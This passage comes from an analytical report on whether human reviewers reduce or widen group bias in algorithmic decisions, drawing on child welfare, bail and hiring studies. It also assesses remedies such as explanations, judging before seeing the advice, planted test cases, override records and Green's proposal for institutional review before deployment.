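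The workers may not have needed to target the bias to reduce the gap. Under the formula for even-handed overrides, *d* and *u* have to add up to 0.55 to reduce a gap from 20 points to 9. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' data, workers declined to investigate 34% of the reports labelled "mandatory" and investigated about 30% of those with the lowest scores, which adds up to 0.64. These figures come from the two ends of the scale and a slightly different period, so the comparison is rough. But ordinary disagreement, at similar rates for both groups, could plausibly explain the whole reduction. GroupLens says that workers reduced the disparity whether or not they intended to.

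The faulty scores show that workers did not disagree with the tool at random. The most likely explanation is that they overruled it for reasons that were mostly sound and mostly unrelated to race, and that this narrowed the gap.

A smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer because, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, a difference in rates may be justified if children in one group are at greater risk. They also found that the algorithm predicted the outcomes it was trained on better than the workers did, although the workers were trying to judge something else. If the extra investigations under the algorithm would have found children in danger, reducing them did harm. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince had already raised a similar concern in an evaluation commissioned by the county, which found that the tool's introduction reduced the racial gap in investigation rates but may have increased the gap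 in accuracy.

Newer work is more reassuring. Rittenhouse (2026) used the introduction of the same tool to estimate its effect on workers' decisions, and found that the tool reduced the differences between Black and white children in both investigations and removals from home. An analysis of error rates suggests that children in both groups were better off. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) had found only slight changes in the same direction.

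In Allegheny County, Cheng and colleagues found that the workers improved on what the tool did alone, and Rittenhouse found that the tool also helped the workers. The case for keeping either one therefore does not depend on the other being useless.

### Recruiters who could skip the recommendations

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) makes a similar comparison for hiring. It studies Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates. Recruiters can check the list and then search for more people, or skip it and only search.

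The study covers 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. Recruiters checked the list for 37,070 of them and skipped it for the other 21,695. Kaya and Bogers calculated a selection ratio by dividing the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the corresponding share of available men.

| Candidates | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations, with no human choice | 0.70 |
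| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who checked the list | 0.85 |
| – of these, chosen from the list | 0.79 |
| – of these, found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

The combination of recruiter and AI produced the highest ratio, and the AI alone produced the lowest. Kaya and Bogers think the AI may have learned from a period when recruiters could still see names and photographs. They also found that recruiters' choices became more balanced at each stage, from the CVs they viewed to the ones they opened to the people they contacted, which they attribute to closer scrutiny.

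The difference between 0.81 and 0.85 is the least secure finding. Recruiters chose when to check the list, often based on the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed. The ratio compares candidates with everyone in the database, whatever their occupation, so vacancies for electricians lower it and those for medical secretaries raise it. If recruiters skipped the list more often for jobs in male-dominated trades, the combination would look better even if the list had no effect.

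The improvement within the list is more convincing. For the vacancies where recruiters checked the list, the AI's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71, and the people recruiters chose from it had a ratio of 0.79. Both ratios cover the same jobs, so the mix of jobs can't explain the difference.

The reason for the recruiters' more balanced choices is less clear. Kaya and Bogers suggest that they may have aimed for diversity, consciously or not. But Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from its recruiters, so they could only have guessed who was a woman from other details in the CV. Here too, a simpler explanation is that they disagreed with the AI for reasons unrelated to gender, which diluted its bias. Differences between individual recruiters also accounted for only 2.7% of the variation, which fits an explanation based on the process better than one based on personal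 commitment to equality.

Combining people and AI did not remove the gender gap in contact rates. Men had the higher rate in 85% of the 87 job categories. Women's rate was 0.59 times men's among electricians and 0.73 times men's even in childcare, where most candidates are women. However, women had the higher rate among candidates for executive jobs.

More balanced lists did not visibly reduce candidates' interest, and vacancies with a higher ratio received very slightly more positive replies. But the company does not know whom employers hired, so the study can't show whether the more balanced lists led to more balanced hiring. The two authors, one of whom works for Jobindex, inferred many candidates' gender from their first names, although the trends were the same among candidates who had stated their gender.

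### What the helpful cases have in common

In the three field settings with a comparison on both sides, review made the gap either larger than both alternatives or smaller than both.

| Setting | Gap compared with people alone | Gap compared with the system alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bail in Kentucky | Wider | Wider |
| Child welfare in Allegheny County | Somewhat narrower | Narrower (9 points, not 20) |
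| Recruiting in Denmark | Narrower (0.85, not 0.81) | Narrower (0.85, not 0.70) |

De-Arteaga and colleagues discussed the hotline with its staff and listed several likely reasons for the workers' success. The workers could listen to the call and consult the original records, so they had information that was missing or incorrect in the score. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They could disagree with the score, although sometimes only with a supervisor's approval. The tool also did not explain its score, which may have encouraged them to look at the records themselves.

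Outside information seems the most promising of these. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw the same six characteristics as the AI, and their choices were no better than chance. They were experienced and completely free to disagree, but had no other information on which to base a better judgement. Danish recruiters, by contrast, could read the CVs and run their own searches. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) likewise found, in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, that the Allegheny workers drew on case details that the tool did not capture.

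Information can't be enough by itself, however. Kentucky's judges also had experience and discretion, and they presumably knew things about the defendants that the score left out, yet the racial gap grew. More information gives reviewers better reasons to overrule the system, but it also helps them justify overrides they already wanted to make. The outcome in Denmark may have differed because recruiters there used their discretion more evenly. They could not see gender and behaved much alike, whereas compliance in Kentucky varied between counties and between defendants.

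None of these studies can separate the possible causes. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge this limit, since they analysed past decisions and could not change one feature of the process while holding the others constant. Comparing a hotline in Pennsylvania with courts in Kentucky doesn't solve the problem, because the two differ in almost everything, including what the tool predicts and what happens to someone who is selected.

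Later research has examined only one factor separately, which is experience. De-Arteaga and colleagues had wondered whether staff who joined after the tool's introduction would overrule it as well as their more experienced colleagues did. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced hotline workers made decisions that matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions without the tool. Closer agreement isn't necessarily worse, since the score is often right. But if the ability to overrule it well depends on having worked without it, the county will lose some of that ability each time a senior worker retires.

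## Ways to make supervision work better, and how to test it

Nobody has isolated what made review work in Allegheny County or at Jobindex, but researchers and regulators have proposed several ways to improve it. Most are plausible, though the evidence for them is thin, partly because few experiments measure whether a remedy changes the gap between groups.

### Showing reviewers the system's bias

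A recruiter who knew that the tool underrated group B could treat its low scores for that group with more suspicion. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea on parole decisions. The 48 online participants were non-experts from the United States, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. The researchers took criminal histories from real records and assigned each one to male and female parole candidates of both races, so no group had a worse record than another.

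Participants worked alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a "fairness explanation", in varying order. The explanation was a chart of how biased the AI was between ethnic groups and how much each input, such as the number of earlier crimes, contributed to that bias.

| | Alone | AI advice | AI advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
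| Correct decisions | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Average gap in accuracy between races | 27 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Average gap in accuracy between sexes | 24 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Gap that chance alone would produce | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 76 | 73 | 65 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the explanations made decisions fairer. Most of their measures, including the difference between races in how often participants denied parole, were significantly lower than when participants worked alone.

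The second-to-last row, which is not from the study, gives a reason for doubt. The researchers measured the size of each participant's gap but not its direction, and participants made four times as many decisions with the explanation as alone. Someone who judges four Black and four white candidates, and happens to get three right in one group and two in the other, has a gap of 25 points. For a person who is right 60% of the time whatever the candidate's race, luck alone would produce average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points. The observed gaps are no larger. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation they ran beforehand found no significant effect of the unequal numbers of decisions, but the observed gaps match those expected from luck so closely that luck should still be considered as an explanation.

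The gap between the sexes shrank about as much as the gap between races, although the chart covered only ethnic bias. This is what we would expect if both gaps shrank because participants made more decisions. Participants followed the AI about as often with the explanation (57%) as without it (59%).

Even with equal numbers of decisions, the experiment could not have shown whether explanations help people correct a biased tool. The AI's advice was right half the time for every group, and a random number generator produced the bias shown on the charts, so participants had no real bias to correct. The experiment did show that participants found the version with the chart significantly harder to use. When asked about the bias it showed, they identified the amount correctly 65% of the time and the direction 60% of the time.

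Other evidence on warnings and explanations is not encouraging. The Joint Research Centre warned the professionals in its study that relying on the discriminatory AI might lead them to discriminate, apparently with little effect. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes in its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation, which suggests that explanations can make bad advice more convincing.

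A chart of overall bias also doesn't tell the recruiter which low scores are wrong. Gaube and colleagues describe a more specific warning in a worked example about hiring. An AI transcribes recorded interviews and then scores them. Poor audio causes transcription errors, which can lower the score, and the errors are worse when the applicant's first language isn't English. The hiring manager therefore sees a warning about transcription errors and audio quality for each interview, and can ignore the score and judge the recording independently.

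This is a better idea than the parole chart because it links the bias to something the reviewer can check in a single case. But it works only for faults that somebody has already identified. Calculating a transcript's true error rate requires a correct transcript to compare it with, so the employer would probably have to estimate it. Gaube and colleagues used the case to illustrate their framework and did not test the warning on reviewers.

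### Judging before seeing the advice

A recruiter who scores an applicant before seeing the tool's score can't anchor that first judgement on it. Psychologists call techniques like this cognitive forcing because they make people think before they can defer. Green and Chen's experiment on assessing defendants' risk gave this approach some support.

A randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 November 2026 had a worse result, with no improvement in performance when physicians judged before seeing the AI's answer. The trial tested diagnostic errors, not bias between groups. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports that 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI whose reliability the researchers reduced from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. In the final block, those who judged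 first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

The AI was wrong every time in that block, and the physicians were right 58% of the time, so they must have rejected its advice more often than not. Yet only six of the 48 volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly. A reviewer can apparently correct many individual outputs without realising that the tool has failed, which is another reason to have someone monitor the overall pattern.

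The trial covered one diagnostic skill, 38% of the physicians were still in training, and the AI failed more abruptly than most tools would. It was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from judging first. But a 2014 trial cited in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) was also disappointing, as cognitive forcing did not reduce diagnostic errors among medical students.

The same paper proposes auditing how far a clinician's errors overlap with the AI's, since neither can catch a mistake that both make. An employer could run a similar audit in hiring by recording the recruiter's decision before showing them the tool's score. Suppose the tool rejected 40 capable applicants, and the recruiter had already rejected 30 of them before seeing its score. The recruiter's independent judgement could then correct only the other ten rejections. The EDPS also suggests asking for a prior decision,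 as a way to detect automation bias.

Judging first eliminates most of the time savings expected from the tool, because the recruiter has to read all 1,000 applications without help. An employer that mainly wants to measure the overlap could have the recruiter judge only a random 100 first, which would take five hours at three minutes each.

### Time, authority, motivation and feedback

Reviewers may also do better if their job is better. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops with four groups of three people from psychology and computer science. Participants first supervised an AI that had graded student answers. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

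Many people supervising AI grading tried to check everything, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they looked for the AI's typical weaknesses, concentrated on borderline grades, or chose answers that were easy and enjoyable to check. Choosing easy and enjoyable answers risks missing bias, because it could leave out students who write in a second language, whose work may also be the hardest for the AI to grade.

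The participants wanted to understand their responsibilities, see how the AI reached its grades, contribute something meaningful, and exchange views with colleagues and the AI. Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with a psychological model of good work to produce 12 considerations for designing reviewers' software. The workshops are useful evidence about why supervision is unpleasant, and people who find a job pointless will probably do it badly. But Faas and colleagues did not test whether reviewers with better software catch more errors or more bias.

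The EDPS paper gives real cases in which reviewers had formal power to intervene but worked under conditions that discouraged it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded repayment of supposedly overpaid benefits, many employees processed debt notices without proper review because management set volume targets.

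In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff understood the system well enough to override it, so more training would not have solved the problem. The EDPS therefore wants organisations to give reviewers time and training, and also to protect them from penalties for overriding. Duke Health's *Comment*, on medical AI, similarly lists knowledge, time, authority and practical ability to intervene, but it leaves out motivation, which was the main thing missing in Robodebt.

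Giving reviewers more time is the most expensive of these. If the recruiter spends ten minutes on each application instead of three, 1,000 applications take 167 hours instead of 50. The employer could keep the total at 50 hours by having the recruiter study a random 200 for 15 minutes each. But if 50 of the 1,000 outputs are unfair, the sample will contain only about ten of them, and even a perfect reviewer would miss the rest. A recruiter who read all 1,000 quickly and noticed 60% of the unfair outputs would find 30. The EDPS also objects that sampling gives no protection to people outside the sample. It suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system is less confident.

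Another option is to add a second reviewer, which the EDPS calls the "four-eyes principle". The second person can check the first one's decisions or judge the same cases separately. Suppose two recruiters each flag 60% of unfair outputs and 10% of fair ones, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| Rule | Unfair outputs flagged (of 50) | Fair outputs flagged (of 950) | Share of flags that are right |
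|---|---|---|---|
| One recruiter | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| Either of two recruiters flags it | 42 | about 180 | 19% |
| Both recruiters flag it | 18 | about 10 | 65% |

Adding a second recruiter doubles the review hours the employer pays for, and the employer still has to choose between missing fewer biased outputs and raising fewer false alarms. The second recruiter also helps less if both tend to miss the same kinds of bias.

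Planted test cases can give supervisors feedback on whether they catch errors. In airport baggage screening, software sometimes inserts a fictional weapon into an X-ray image, and staff learn at once whether they caught it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) suggests adapting this method, called Threat Image Projection, to the supervision of automated decisions. It would give recruiters some of the feedback they never get when real candidates are wrongly rejected, though somebody has to create convincing test cases.

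### Written criteria and override records

Recruiters and bankers told the Joint Research Centre that they wanted to know what to look for before overriding a recommendation. An employer could give them written guidance, for example that a recruiter should reinstate an applicant whose application shows relevant experience the tool overlooked, but should not reject a recommended applicant because of a vague doubt about "fit". The EDPS recommends guidance of this kind wherever a decision has no objectively correct answer.

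Little direct evidence shows that written criteria reduce bias. Participants in Jakob and colleagues' study could apply an exact rule for pay rises, but employers rarely have one for interviews. Criteria can also be biased. A rule that lets recruiters reject anyone with an unexplained employment gap will affect people who looked after children more than others. Stricter criteria also leave recruiters less room to consider applicants individually, which was the justification for involving a person.

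The employer should therefore check how recruiters apply the criteria. A useful record contains the tool's recommendation, the final decision, the criterion the recruiter relied on, and the applicant's group, which the recruiter doesn't need to see. For each group, an analyst can then calculate how often recruiters reject people the tool selected and how often they select people it rejected. Colorado's rules already give employers a reason to keep evidence of overrides, but not to compare them by group.

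The overall rate of agreement is much less informative. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS points out that this might reflect either justified trust or a lack of independent judgement. Breaking down the other 5% of decisions by group and direction would at least show whom they helped.

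Even this comparison needs care when overrides are rare. If the recruiter drops 15 of the 150 people recommended from group A and five of the 105 from group B, the rates are 10% and 5%, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Different rates may also be justified if the tool makes more mistakes about one group. The records can show where to look, but someone still has to read the applications.

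The extra work is small if the software already logs both decisions. Collecting data on group membership is harder because of the legal and practical obstacles that affect all pattern monitoring.

### Checklists and experiments

An employer that adopts these measures still has to find out whether they work. In their 2025 paper on compliance with the AI Act, Langer and colleagues compare two ways to do so. An auditor could use a checklist to check, for example, whether the reviewer has had adequate training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Researchers could instead have reviewers supervise the system for a set period and measure whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly.

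A small business can complete a checklist cheaply and without hiring a psychologist, but a recruiter could meet every item and still never notice a biased output. An experiment measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it takes time and expertise. Its result may not apply to another employer, or even to the same employer after a software update or staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when the checklist result is unclear.

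The suggested rule seems too generous to the checklist. It would never trigger an experiment in the most worrying case, where an employer clearly passes but its reviewers catch almost nothing. Running small experiments at a random selection of employers that pass would be safer.

Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible. The risk is greater with fairness because its definitions conflict, so the tester needs to choose the standard before seeing the results.

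What to measure depends on the aim of supervision. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding aims. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person finds inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person and the system together do better than either would alone. A stop button might be enough for a handover, but reducing bias normally requires at least error detection.

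The framework includes a template for documenting who monitors what, how they assess risks, when they intervene and what authority they have. This is more useful than a list of yes-or-no items because it can reveal missing links between roles. In the hiring case, a manager reviews individual interviews, a technician watches fairness measures for whole groups, and compliance officers investigate reported problems. Each has to alert the others, so an auditor can check whether a warning from the technician reached the manager. However, a completed template only describes the process.

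*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2026) reports on a seminar where experts proposed ways to measure the results of oversight. The proposed measures include reviewers' knowledge and mental workload, the time taken to resolve a problem, the cost to the organisation, and the AI system's performance with and without oversight. The last is the most important for bias, provided that "performance" includes the disparity between groups. The group that discussed hiring also asked what a "safe state" would be for a system that doesn't operate in real time. This is a practical problem for the AI Act's stop button, because an employer that halts its hiring tool with 1,000 applicants waiting for an answer needs a plan for processing them without it.

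### Planting cases with a known answer

It is hard to know which real outputs are biased, but testers can avoid this problem by introducing the bias themselves. For example, a tester can give a strong application a wrongly low score and see whether the recruiter objects. Neely recommends testing reviewers with known errors, measuring how often they catch them, and setting thresholds at which a decision must go from the machine to a person.

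To check for group bias, the tester should also vary the applicants' group and compare how often recruiters reinstate equally strong applicants from each group. The tester should also include weak applications that deserve their low scores, to count how often recruiters wrongly reinstate them.

Planted cases have their own weaknesses. Reviewers who know about the test may be more alert, though this is partly an advantage if testers keep planting cases indefinitely. The cases also cover only the kinds of bias that the tester thought of. And a high catch rate for obvious errors, such as a score of 5 out of 100 for an excellent applicant, is weak evidence that reviewers will catch errors in close calls.

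### A test for the hiring example

An employer with 1,000 applicants, 500 in each group, could combine planted cases with a comparison of final outcomes:

1. Before the test, it writes down which measures it will use and which results would make it change the process. For example, recruiters must reinstate at least half of the wrongly rejected planted applicants, at similar rates in both groups.
2. It takes 120 past applications from people who went on to do the job well, disguises them, and marks them "not recommended". A random draw decides whether each one carries details that suggest group A or group B, with 60 in each.
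3. It prepares 120 weak applications in the same way, then mixes all 240 into the recruiters' normal work. Someone removes them before the employer sends out invitations.
4. For the 1,000 real applicants, it records the tool's recommendation and the final decision, and calculates the selection ratio for both.
5. It interviews a random 50 of the applicants rejected after review in each group, to estimate how many capable people the whole process still misses.
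6. In the next round of hiring, it hides the tool's score for a random half of the applications, to learn what recruiters would do alone.

The planted cases add 12 hours of reading at three minutes each. With 60 strong applications per group, the employer has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between reinstatement rates of 60% and 35%. It would need about 385 per group to detect a difference between 60% and 50%, so a small employer might have to spread the test over several years or share it with others.

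Suppose the real applicants produce these results:

| | Group A | Group B | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's recommendations | 150 | 105 | 0.70 |
| Dropped by recruiters | 15 | 10 | |
| Added by recruiters | 20 | 30 | |
| Final selection | 155 | 125 | 0.81 |
| Final selection if override rates had been equal | 159 | 121 | 0.76 |

The ratio has risen above the four-fifths threshold, but it would have risen to 0.76 even if recruiters had made the same number of overrides at equal rates for both groups. The rest of the increase came from recruiters adding 7.6% of the rejected applicants from group B and 5.7% of those from group A, a difference that could easily be chance. So review narrowed the gap in this batch, but the employer doesn't yet know whether the recruiters recognised any bias. The planted cases provide better evidence of that.

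The interviews in step 5 are the most expensive part, and with 50 people in each group, the estimates would be uncertain by more than ten percentage points. The interviews are still worth doing because without them the employer can't tell whether recruiters narrowed the gap by finding good applicants or by choosing people almost at random. They also give 100 rejected applicants another chance.

An employer that can't afford all this could start with steps 1 and 4, which require little more than a spreadsheet and data on group membership. That would show whether the final gap is acceptable, though not why.

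### Green's case for review before deployment

If testing shows that supervision doesn't work, the organisation has to decide whether to keep the system. Ben Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that policymakers have mostly avoided this question. He surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight, including 23 proposed or enacted laws, and found two flaws.

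The first problem is that the policies rely on people to do something that, according to most of the research he reviewed, they can't do reliably. The second, which follows from the first, is that requiring a person to make the final decision helps agencies justify a controversial algorithm without fixing it. The requirement also gives the public a false sense of security and lets vendors and agencies shift the blame for harm to the front-line worker who failed to stop it.

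Green proposes making the institution, rather than the individual reviewer, the main safeguard, while still allowing human oversight and government use of algorithms. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, and give evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. It should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with a human reviewer. The agency would then publish its justification for public review, and could not use the algorithm until the review had approved it.

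At present, the employer in the hiring example can point to a trained recruiter with the power to override the tool when defending a selection ratio of 0.70. Under Green's approach, it would have to show beforehand that such recruiters actually correct the tool's mistakes. If they don't, it could not use their presence as a defense.

Some later evidence weakens the first part of Green's argument. The hotline workers in Allegheny County and the recruiters in Denmark had smaller gaps than their algorithms would have produced alone. But neither study shows that reviewers can reliably find biased outputs, and the racial gap in Kentucky grew. These mixed results count against a general claim that oversight fails, but they support Green's demand for evidence about each use.

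He also criticises human oversight only in a narrow sense, meaning a person's judgement at the moment the algorithm produces a specific prediction. An analyst who compares outcomes between groups and can have the tool withdrawn is closer to the institutional control he favours.

The EDPS accepts much of the critique, including that relying on reviewers alone can legitimise defective systems. It recommends complementing human oversight with institutional review, such as public evaluation and approval before deployment, and would prohibit unlawful systems. To limit blame-shifting, it wants organisations to investigate the causes of a failure instead of stopping at the person who missed it. If a recruiter let a biased rejection stand, investigators would ask how many applications the recruiter had that day and whether anyone had told them about the tool's weaknesses.

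The EDPS also discusses Johann Laux's proposal for "institutionalised distrust", which means designing oversight on the assumption that reviewers may be biased or make mistakes. Organisations would have to justify using a system, rotate the people who supervise it, involve several people in decisions, and test their oversight and publish the results. Affected people could challenge decisions in court. These measures would continue Green's proposal after approval, when the tool and its reviewers may change. Laux acknowledges that they would not guarantee risk-free systems.

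Institutional review can be as ineffective as individual review. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students suffered disproportionately. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Green's second stage is meant to avoid this by requiring approval before a system can be used. It could still fail if the reviewers lacked expertise or approved whatever agencies submitted. A biased system might also be harder to challenge once it had official approval.

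The proposal also fits public agencies better than private employers. A city council can hold a public vote on an algorithm for welfare claims, but it is unclear who would approve a company's hiring tool. A regulator could approve it, at considerable cost, or the company could publish its test results and let applicants, unions and courts respond. Colorado, by contrast, has dropped its planned impact assessments.

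Finally, an agency may not be able to prove that oversight works before anyone has tried it. Allegheny County could hardly have known in advance how its hotline workers would respond to the risk scores, and a strict rule requiring such proof might have kept out a tool that, by Rittenhouse's estimates, reduced racial differences in investigations and removals. A limited trial would avoid this problem. The agency could run the algorithm on past cases, include some with known errors, and have reviewers work on them without affecting anyone. It could then submit the results when it seeks approval.
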